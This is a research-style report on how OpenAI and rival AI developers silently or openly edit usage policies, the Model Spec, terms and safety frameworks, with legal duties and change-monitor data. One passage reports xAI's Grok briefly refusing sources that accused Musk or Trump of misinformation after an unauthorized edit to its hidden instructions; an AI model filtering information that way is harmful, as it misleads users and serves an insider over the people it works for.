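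The October 29, 2025 log entry refers to "a universal set of policies" across OpenAI's products. Readers could tell from it that OpenAI had merged several sets of rules, but not which rules had changed. It doesn't mention the clause on legal and medical advice that people mistook for a new ban. The law firm Baker Donelson gave more detail, connecting the clause to new state laws on AI in health care and to a similar revision by Anthropic that August. OpenAI had also put a banner on the page linking to an explanation and to the old text.

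The entry for October 21, 2026 is much better, because it names five subjects and gives the date the changes would take effect, 30 days later. Outsiders could find the new rule for resellers without an archived copy. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) reported the rule the day after the entry's date, with details that are not in the policy itself, such as OpenAI's examples of the services it had in mind.

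Even this entry omits a change. The 2025 policy forbade "tailored advice that requires a license" without a professional's involvement. The 2026 policy forbids "building or offering AI tools" that give others such advice, and adds that users may not imply that the AI holds professional credentials. The new wording helpfully makes clear that the rule doesn't cover someone who asks ChatGPT about their own lease, the point that had confused people a year earlier. OpenAI did not mention this wording in the log or on its help page about the update, unless "requirements for high-stakes uses" was meant to cover it. It made the edit silently, either by leaving it out of the note on the October revision or by changing the clause at some other time in the previous year without any note.

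The entry also uses "clarify" for some changes that extend the rules. In the previous version, OpenAI (2025) followed its ban on automating high-stakes decisions with a list of 13 areas. The 2026 text adds intelligence work and introduces the list with "such as," so the rule can now cover areas that OpenAI doesn't name. "Clarify" better fits the new section on training other models, because the terms of use already banned using ChatGPT's output to build competing models. But the section spells out much that the older ban left to interpretation. For example, a company that uses OpenAI's models to write grading rubrics for a rival's training run breaks the rule even if it never trains a model itself.

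OpenAI does not log small edits. ConductAtlas recorded a change to one sentence on the page on June 25, 2026. The change was probably trivial, and OpenAI's log has no entry for it.

Along with the log, the page has a link to the previous version and a sign-up form for updates. The link is more useful because it lets a reader compare the previous version with the current one without an archive. People who sign up hear about a change only if OpenAI decides it is worth a message.

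### The Model Spec's public history

The Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave, has the best-documented history of any OpenAI text. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI put the document in the public domain and said it planned to publish new versions regularly on the code-sharing site GitHub, but would stop writing a blog post for every update. OpenAI's GitHub repository holds the source text and every version released from February 12, 2025 onward, but not the first version, from May 2024.

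Each version also has its own dated web address, so a critic can cite the exact text and expect it not to change. This matters because the Spec contains promises as well as instructions for models. For example, OpenAI commits to optimizing ChatGPT's answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue. If OpenAI removed that promise, anyone could find the deletion by comparing two official versions.

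OpenAI summarizes many of the updates in its *Model Release Notes* (2026). The notes for September 12, 2025 explain that OpenAI had renamed the highest level of authority from "Platform" to "Root" and placed it above "System," whereas the two levels had previously been equal. The notes for August 18, 2026 report that OpenAI removed outdated guidance for older models and made "a few other small changes and copy edits." The October 2026 announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, has a part titled "New and retired sections."

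Readers still have reason to compare versions for themselves. Mowshowitz, who also blogs as thezvi, had found the Preparedness Framework's list of changes incomplete. For *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), Mowshowitz used a diff of the old and new texts, and saw many passages moved or reworded but judged the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. OpenAI publishes both versions, so other readers can check that judgment.

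OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) makes a general argument for publishing rules: "they constrain change by requiring any change to be explicit." This is true of the Spec because it has a dated archive, but publication alone doesn't have that effect. OpenAI's military ban was also a published rule, and only someone who had kept the old page could see that it had been removed.

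### Notice under the terms of use and privacy policy

The Terms of Use require OpenAI to give users at least 30 days' notice, by email or inside the product, of changes to the terms that "materially adversely impact" them. All other changes take effect as soon as OpenAI posts them. OpenAI initially decides which changes are adverse, and a user who disagrees with a change has to stop using the service.

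Under OpenAI's terms, arbitration is the private process that replaces most lawsuits. Users who opt out of an update to the arbitration terms within 30 days after it takes effect remain bound by the last version they agreed to. Two users can therefore be bound by different arbitration terms on the same day, and each needs a copy of the version that applies to them.

The promise as worded covers only "these Terms," and the usage policies are a separate document. OpenAI still gave exactly 30 days' notice of the November 2026 rules. It may have given similar notice in 2025, when the new text was online at least 26 days before it took effect.

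Even if the promise covered the usage policies, it would not have helped anyone worried about military use. Removing a ban gives customers more freedom, so it doesn't affect them adversely, and OpenAI could have made the change without notice. The clause protects users against stricter terms but does nothing for people outside the contract, who may care more about looser terms.

OpenAI promised less in the 2025 version of its privacy policy. It said it would post the new text with a new effective date, unless the law required some other notice. California requires websites that collect personal data to state their privacy policy's effective date and explain how they will tell users about material changes, but it doesn't require them to send an email.

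### Pages without a log

| Text | What shows readers that it changed | Older text from OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model Spec | Version date, release notes | Every version since February 12, 2025 |
| Usage policies | Effective date, changelog | Link to the previous version |
| Terms of Use | Effective date, direct notice of adverse changes | Link to the previous version |
| Preparedness Framework | Version number, date, list of key changes | 2023 version still online |
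| Blog and launch posts | Publication date, sometimes a dated note | None linked |
| Help articles | A relative date, such as "22 hours ago" | None linked |
| Charter | Nothing | None linked |
| National security principles | Nothing | None linked |

The careers and safety pages also belong near the bottom of this table. On September 5, 2026, ConductAtlas (2026) recorded that the safety page had lost several links to system cards and gained a "Load more" button. The links may only have moved behind the button, but without a change log, readers can't tell whether OpenAI changed the layout or decided to feature fewer safety documents.

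Pages on data use raise the same problem with more at stake. ConductAtlas (2026) logged four changes in May 2026 to OpenAI's page on how it handles data from API customers. Three affected only the formatting of links. The other, on May 28, modified seven of the page's 107 sentences, and ConductAtlas published no description of it. Some of the seven may be false alarms, but API customers would want to know what changed because they send OpenAI their own clients' information.

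### The promise of April 2026

In *Our principles*, Altman promised that OpenAI would be "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change." His reason was that OpenAI had become "a much larger force in the world" than it was a few years earlier. The post gives one example of a possible change, a period in which OpenAI trades some of its users' freedom for more protection against AI's risks.

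Altman set out no procedure for keeping the pledge. He didn't say where OpenAI would announce a change, and the page has a date but no version number or change log. It is also unclear which texts count as "operating principles." The five principles in the post surely do, but Altman didn't mention the usage policies or the Preparedness Framework, which affect OpenAI's operations far more directly.

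OpenAI does not seem to have changed the five principles since, and it repeated them in its public policy agenda that June, so the pledge has not yet been tested directly.

On a broader reading of the pledge, OpenAI has a mixed record. In July it acknowledged that its approach to military work had evolved, but it put the resulting principles in an undated PDF. For the November usage policies it gave the date and most of the substance. Its help page said it updates the rules so that they are not "overly restrictive" and to strengthen protections for users, which would fit any revision, whether it loosened the rules or tightened them. The unmarked changes to Astra's benchmark scores came in September, less than five months after the pledge, though test scores are not principles.

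### US consumer law and changed data terms

On February 13, 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, warned that a company may be acting unfairly or deceptively if it starts using customers' data more freely, for example to train AI, and tells them only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms or privacy policy. The warning was a blog post that explained how the agency interprets existing law and created no new duty. That law, Section 5 of the FTC Act, bans unfair and deceptive business practices by companies of any size.

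The FTC had brought such cases before. In 2004 it settled with Gateway Learning, which sold the "Hooked on Phonics" reading program. The company had rented out customers' details despite promising not to, then rewrote its privacy policy to allow it. It gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals. In 2023 the genetic testing company 1Health.io agreed to pay $75,000 in a case partly about retroactive changes to its privacy policy that let it share data with more kinds of companies. The sums are small because the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. It obtains an order instead, and breaking the order can cost more than $50,000 per violation.

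This body of law matters for OpenAI's privacy policy and the data clauses in its terms. ConductAtlas reported in May 2026 that OpenAI had expanded its privacy terms to allow sharing data with marketing partners, and in June that it had removed some controls over personalized ads. ConductAtlas's summaries have been wrong before, so these reports need checking against the text of the policies. If they are right, the legal questions would be whether OpenAI applied the new terms to data it had already collected, and how it told users. The FTC has not publicly accused OpenAI of anything on this point.

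The 2024 warning has little bearing on the other edits. Ending the military ban, for instance, didn't change what OpenAI did with anyone's data. A misleading benchmark figure could in principle violate Section 5 as false advertising, but it would do so whether or not OpenAI had edited it.

### California and New York on safety frameworks

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, has the clearest American rule on changing a safety text. It applies to "large frontier developers," companies that have trained or started training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Such a company must review its published safety framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification," it has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. Only the state's attorney general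 can sue to enforce these duties, seeking up to $1 million per violation.

The rule leaves gaps that matter for detecting silent edits. The law doesn't define "material," and it doesn't require developers to list every change or keep the old text online. A company can also follow a new version internally for up to 30 days before publishing it, and anyone monitoring the page during that time would see no change. Developers may redact the published text to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but they have to describe the kind of information they removed and explain why.

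If the law had applied in April 2025, OpenAI would have had to publish reasons for the material changes in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI did give reasons for several of them. It would also have had to justify dropping the tests of fine-tuned models, but only if that change was material, and Adler and OpenAI might well have disagreed about that. Today the duty clearly covers the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI adopted to satisfy the law, but it may not cover an edit to the Preparedness Framework alone.

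SB 53 has no rule on editing a system card after its release, even when the card serves as the transparency report the law requires. Its ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk would apply to a dishonest edit, but not to a quiet deletion that left the rest of the card accurate.

New York's RAISE Act will add a second set of duties when it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to California's law. The amended act has the same computing and revenue thresholds as California's and a similar duty to publish and justify material changes. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the bill the legislature passed in June 2025.

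### The EU code of practice

The European rules call for the most detailed record, but mostly for regulators to see. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk." It presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Companies can show that they meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, which OpenAI has signed.

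Under the code's safety chapter, each update to a company's safety framework must come with a version number, the date and a changelog describing how and why the framework changed. These requirements cover the same "when, how, and why" as Altman's pledge, but they came nine months before it. The company must also send the updated framework to a regulator, the European Commission's AI Office, within five business days. The public is entitled to at most a summary, and only if one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

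The code also covers usage policies, because the documentation that the Act requires for each model includes its acceptable-use rules. Signatories must keep old versions of this documentation for ten years after the model's release. If OpenAI dropped a ban, the AI Office could ask for the earlier wording, but a journalist could not.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models that break the Act up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A poor changelog would presumably count only as evidence of a violation.

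| Rule | OpenAI texts it reaches | Duty when the text changes | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC Act, Section 5 | Privacy policy, data clauses in the terms | No surreptitious, retroactive loosening | Usually an order first, then over $50,000 per violation of it |
| SB 53 (California) | Frontier Governance Framework | Publish the new text and a justification within 30 days | $1 million per violation |
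| RAISE Act (New York, from 2027) | The same kind of framework | Much the same as in California | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Safety framework, model documentation | Versioned changelog to the AI Office; old documentation kept for ten years | 3% of turnover or €15 million |

None of these rules requires OpenAI to announce an edit to the Charter, the company values, a policy paper or a launch post, or to tell the public when it loosens a usage policy.

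### Complaints about wording

No regulator appears to have brought a case against OpenAI over changed wording. The nearest public complaint concerned the meaning of text that OpenAI had not changed. In February 2026 The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without the safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with High cybersecurity capability. OpenAI denied this, arguing that the framework required them only for models that could also act on their own for long periods, but it conceded that the wording was ambiguous.

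OpenAI can settle the ambiguity when it rewrites the framework. If the new text states OpenAI's own reading, the company could reasonably call the edit a clarification, while The Midas Project could call it the removal of a safeguard. California's attorney general might then have to decide whether the change was material.

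## Whether OpenAI's unannounced edits are unusual

OpenAI's unannounced edits are probably not unusual in kind. Companies change their terms often and seldom promise to tell users what changed. Google dropped a pledge on weapons in much the same way as OpenAI dropped its military ban. Nobody seems to have checked the same documents at each company in the same way, so it is unknown whether OpenAI makes such edits more often than its rivals.

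### How often companies change their policies

*The Fine Print Is Anything but Sticky*, by Ireland and Beelen, covers 861 terms of use from 50 well-known platforms, including Google, Facebook and PayPal, from 1999 to 2025. The platforms changed their terms an average of 1.42 times a year, and many of the revisions were extensive. Negotiated contracts, such as those for government bonds, change much more slowly. Ireland and Beelen suggest that platforms change their terms more often because they can easily do so on their own.

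AI developers seem to revise their privacy policies more often than that. Tao, Pan and colleagues used the Wayback Machine to collect every distinct version they could find up to August 2025 for *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025). The yearly rates below are based on their counts and dates and exclude each developer's first version.

| Developer | Versions | Period | Changes per year |
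|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 12 | September 2023 to May 2025 | 6.6 |
| Anthropic | 13 | February 2023 to May 2025 | 5.3 |
| xAI | 9 | November 2023 to July 2025 | 4.8 |
| OpenAI | 22 | February 2021 to June 2025 | 4.8 |
| DeepSeek | 7 | November 2023 to July 2025 | 3.6 |
| Cohere | 5 | April 2021 to September 2024 | 1.2 |

OpenAI has the most versions mainly because its record starts earlier. Its total also seems to cover two policies, one of them for Europe, so the rate for each policy is lower than it appears in the table.

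Many of the changes coincided with new products. Others followed pressure from regulators, as when OpenAI expanded its policy a month after Italy banned ChatGPT in March 2023. Tao and colleagues treat these matches as correlations, not proof of cause. Their study excludes usage policies, so it has no comparison for the military ban.

OpenAI's popularity is another reason to expect frequent edits. *Privacy Policies over Time* (Amos, Acar and colleagues, 2020) analyzed more than a million privacy policies from over 130,000 websites and found that popular sites updated theirs more often. Updates peaked in 2018, when the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect. The study compared one copy of each policy per half-year and counted an update only if consecutive copies were at most 95% similar. It would not have counted the deletion of one short ban from a long policy if nothing else had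 changed.

### How often companies tell users

In *Sneak in Contracts* (2021), Becher and Benoliel examined the sign-up contracts of 500 of the most popular US websites that use them. According to Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, 472 of the contracts let the company change the terms on its own. Jotwell also reports that of the 479 with any clause on changes, only 5% to 6% promised to tell customers that a change had happened, and none promised to tell them what it was.

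OpenAI's promise of 30 days' notice for changes that hurt users would have put it in that small minority. The comparison is a little generous to OpenAI because the sample is more than five years old and standards may have risen since. Companies can also give notice without having promised it.

Privacy policies look somewhat better. Wagner (2022), in *Privacy Policies Across the Ages*, used machine learning to classify 56,416 policies from 1996 to 2021. 34% provided for notice of changes in the policy itself, 37% for notice on the website and 22% for personal notice to users. Wagner still lists the lack of effective notice among the worrying trends.

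Large technology companies vary widely in whether they commit to notifying users directly before new terms take effect. Ranking Digital Rights' *F2a. Changes to terms of service* scored 14 digital platforms on this in 2020. Samsung and the South Korean company Kakao got 75 out of 100, Microsoft 59, Google 33, Apple 17 and Amazon 13. The median was 29.

These studies mostly measure companies' promises to give notice. The best evidence on actual notices is a small Open Terms Archive study of YouTube, Facebook, LinkedIn and TikTok in late 2025. Of the 14 changes it covers, seven came without advance notice, and for five of those the study found no message to users outside the policy itself. For example, YouTube removed colloidal silver from its list of harmful substances, and LinkedIn banned political ads in its community guidelines. The study chose its examples to illustrate different kinds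 of disclosure, so it can't show how often platforms change policies without notice.

*Hidden Contracts* (Becher and Benoliel, 2023) reports that leading online firms routinely keep superseded contracts out of public view. OpenAI is more open about earlier versions of its usage policies and terms of use. *The Governance of Intimacy* (2026) studied six platforms that people use for AI romance and found that only Grok, made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, let users read earlier terms. But Grok's terms also allow xAI to notify users of a change just by updating the date at the top.

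Most unannounced edits may have ordinary explanations. *ConsentDiff at Scale* (2025) mentions new page templates, changes of supplier and adjustments for one country's law as common reasons for changing a privacy policy without notice. This is background in the paper, which doesn't measure how common each reason is.

### Similar edits at other AI developers

Google's change is the closest match to OpenAI's military edit. On February 4, 2025, Google removed a section of its AI principles headed "AI applications we will not pursue," which had ruled out weapons, surveillance that violated international norms, and technologies "likely to cause overall harm." Google had adopted the principles in 2018, apparently in response to an employee revolt over Project Maven, a US defense program, according to *If you don’t like Google’s AI principles… well, it has others* (Bicheno, 2025).

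Reporters recovered the old text in the usual ways. *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) relied on screenshots, and the Washington Post used an Internet Archive copy, according to OODA Loop. Google answered both outlets with a blog post that two of its executives had published the same day. The executives wrote that AI had become much more widespread and that companies in democracies needed to serve government and national security clients. A Google spokesperson declined to answer the Post's specific questions about weapons and surveillance.

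The post had a section on "Updating AI Principles" but, as Bicheno noted, did not highlight the removal. This was a third-degree edit, like OpenAI's in January 2024. Google was more open about its reasons than OpenAI had been in its changelog, since readers could at least learn from the post that Google wanted national security work.

Anthropic's case, a month later, is less clear. The Midas Project noticed that Anthropic had removed commitments it made to the Biden administration in July 2023 from the part of its website that tracked them. According to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025), the removed commitments included promises to share information about managing AI risks and to research bias and discrimination, while promises about AI-generated sexual images remained. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder,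 replied that this "isn’t a change in substance" and said Anthropic still followed the commitments and was working on a fix.

Anthropic's reply is more convincing than OpenAI's explanation about clarity, because Clark publicly reaffirmed the missing promises. But Anthropic had removed them from a page meant to help outsiders check whether it was keeping them. By July 2026, Anthropic grouped its voluntary commitments on that page by subject, explaining that the sets of promises overlap.

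Anthropic openly announced a much larger retreat. In February 2026, version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the counterpart of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, dropped the company's central promise to pause development if it couldn't meet its safety thresholds. Gallagher reports that Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, publicly explained the change. Karnofsky said the old rules had put "enormous" pressure on the company to declare that its models lacked dangerous abilities. A company can therefore make few silent edits and still weaken its promises a great deal.

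Meta added the controversial text when it published new commercial terms, which were due to take effect on October 30, 2026. The terms authorized Meta to crawl websites associated with its business customers and to "use any content from such domains, web pages, or URLs" to train and improve its products. On October 15, Nieman Lab, which covers journalism, reported that three legal experts had read the terms and that virtually every news organization has an account the new terms would cover. James Grimmelmann of Cornell called the clause clear permission to train AI on publishers' sites.

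Meta first replied that it had only gathered existing language from several sets of terms and that "there is no change to how Meta uses web crawlers." On October 17 it deleted the sentence about using the content, and a spokesperson said the crawling terms had only ever applied to ads and business products. Bot Mutiny's *Meta Removes Commercial Terms Language Experts Said Allowed Scraping of News Sites* (2026), which summarizes the coverage, found no report on whether the terms still permitted crawling.

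Meta posted its new terms in advance, so they were not a silent edit in the same sense as the others. Advance publication was valuable because it gave outsiders time to object before the clause took effect.

There seems to be no comparable documented case of xAI silently deleting a promise. Its best-known unannounced change was to Grok's hidden instructions. In February 2025, Grok briefly refused to use sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. According to Fortune (2025), xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had changed the instructions without asking anyone. Those instructions guide the model's behavior and are not public commitments, so the incident is weak evidence of how xAI edits its policies.

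xAI does revise its terms in ways that matter to users. Visualping's *xAI Adds Grokipedia, Tightens Legal Protections in New Terms*, by a company that sells page monitoring, reports that the version it detected in November 2025 changed how long users have to sue and where they can do so. A monitor logged another revision on October 16, 2026, four days after its stated effective date. Users may have had no advance notice, although the monitor could also have been late.

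### Why OpenAI's edits are easier to find

Monitors watch more of OpenAI's pages than of its competitors'. ConductAtlas' *AI governance observatory* lists 17 documents for OpenAI, eight each for Anthropic and Mistral, five for xAI and three for Google Gemini. If every company edited each document equally often, ConductAtlas would log more than three times as many changes for OpenAI as for xAI. Reporters probably add to the imbalance, since readers know ChatGPT and a story about an edit by OpenAI is easier to get published than one about the same edit by Mistral.

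Tao and colleagues found several edits by other companies that might well have made headlines if they had been OpenAI's. Mistral had claimed to use "best practices" to filter personal data out of its training material, then changed this to "good practices." It also added a promise to keep personal data secure throughout training, then removed it in the next version. xAI lowered the age below which it considers a user a child from 18 to 13. The researchers found these edits by comparing every version they had, including those nobody had complained about.

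News coverage also favors deletions. Most of the 3,463 sentence-level edits in that study were additions, yet most of the well-known OpenAI cases involve deletions, such as the removal of the military ban or the word "safely." A deleted promise makes a simple story because the old text suggests what the company may now do. Added safeguards rarely get as much attention. For instance, OpenAI's unlogged requirement for approval of national security uses did not attract attention similar to that given to the removal of the military ban.

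Additions can also be bad for users, as Meta's terms illustrate. In a privacy policy, a new sentence often describes additional data the company collects, and anyone who looks only for missing promises will overlook it.

The word "quietly" in a headline is poor evidence that a company gave no notice. It appears in SiliconANGLE's *Google quietly changes stance on using AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) and in The Daily Beast's *Google Quietly Lifts Ban on AI Use for Surveillance and Weapons*, although Google had published its blog post that day. The Daily Beast also mentions that Google had added a note to its 2018 announcement pointing readers to the new principles. The word is defensible because Google did not draw attention to what it had removed, but a reader of the headline would probably assume there had been no announcement. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for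 weapons or surveillance* (2025), a story from the news agency AFP, describes the same edit without the word.

All these effects make OpenAI look worse than its competitors, but they don't show that its true rate of silent edits is low. Silent edits to its less popular pages may have gone unnoticed, for example. A fair comparison would need the same types of document from each company, equally frequent checks and a search for announcements of every change. It would also need to include edits that turned out to be harmless.

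### How many logged changes altered a commitment

ConductAtlas' records for three OpenAI pages allow a rough estimate of how often a logged change matters. They cover every change logged on each page from the start of monitoring to the date shown.

| Page | Period in 2026 | Logged changes | Known to alter a commitment | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage policies | May 11 to July 29 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
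| API data page | May 12 to May 29 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Safety page | May 12 to August 19 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | | 13 | 0 | 2 |

All five changes to the usage policies now look trivial. According to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Usage Policies* (2026), the change logged on June 25 removed a list of languages from the page header. ConductAtlas logged the return of the language options four days later.

At most two of the 13 changes (15%) altered a commitment, and possibly none did. The two unexplained changes are the seven modified sentences on the API data page and the three sentences that may have been added to the safety page. ConductAtlas logged both on May 28, so a site-wide layout change could explain them just as well as two separate edits.

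The sample of 13 changes is too small for a precise estimate. Even if both unexplained changes were harmless, the true share of changes that altered a commitment could be as high as one in five. If that share were about 21% and the changes were independent, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in 13, since (1 − 0.21)¹³ ≈ 0.05.

The three pages are also only a small part of what ConductAtlas tracks, and the estimate depends on the period. In September 2026, for example, ConductAtlas logged two new sections in OpenAI's service terms, including one that makes users responsible for what their AI agents do. If the usage-policy period ran to November, it would include the major revision that OpenAI announced in October. The estimate is therefore best read as a warning about raw counts on these pages, not as a measure of how often OpenAI changes its promises.

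ConductAtlas' severity labels are fairly good at marking formatting changes as unimportant. For instance, ConductAtlas rated a July 12 change to OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework "Low." The change removed the title from the opening line and added a loading indicator, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Frontier Governance Framework* (2026). The indicator suggests that the monitor saved the page before it finished loading, which might also explain why sentences appeared and disappeared on the safety page.

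The labels are less reliable for changes that might matter. ConductAtlas also rated the May 24 change to the safety page "Low" and "Neutral," although its summary described the removal of statements about safety testing. That summary was wrong, and the rating was probably right only for that reason.

ConductAtlas's rating system is also designed around the effect on users. OpenAI gave customers more freedom when it ended its military ban, so a system like this could have labeled that change "Neutral" or even favorable. ConductAtlas did not rate the May 28 change to the API data page, which needed an explanation more than any other change in that page's record.
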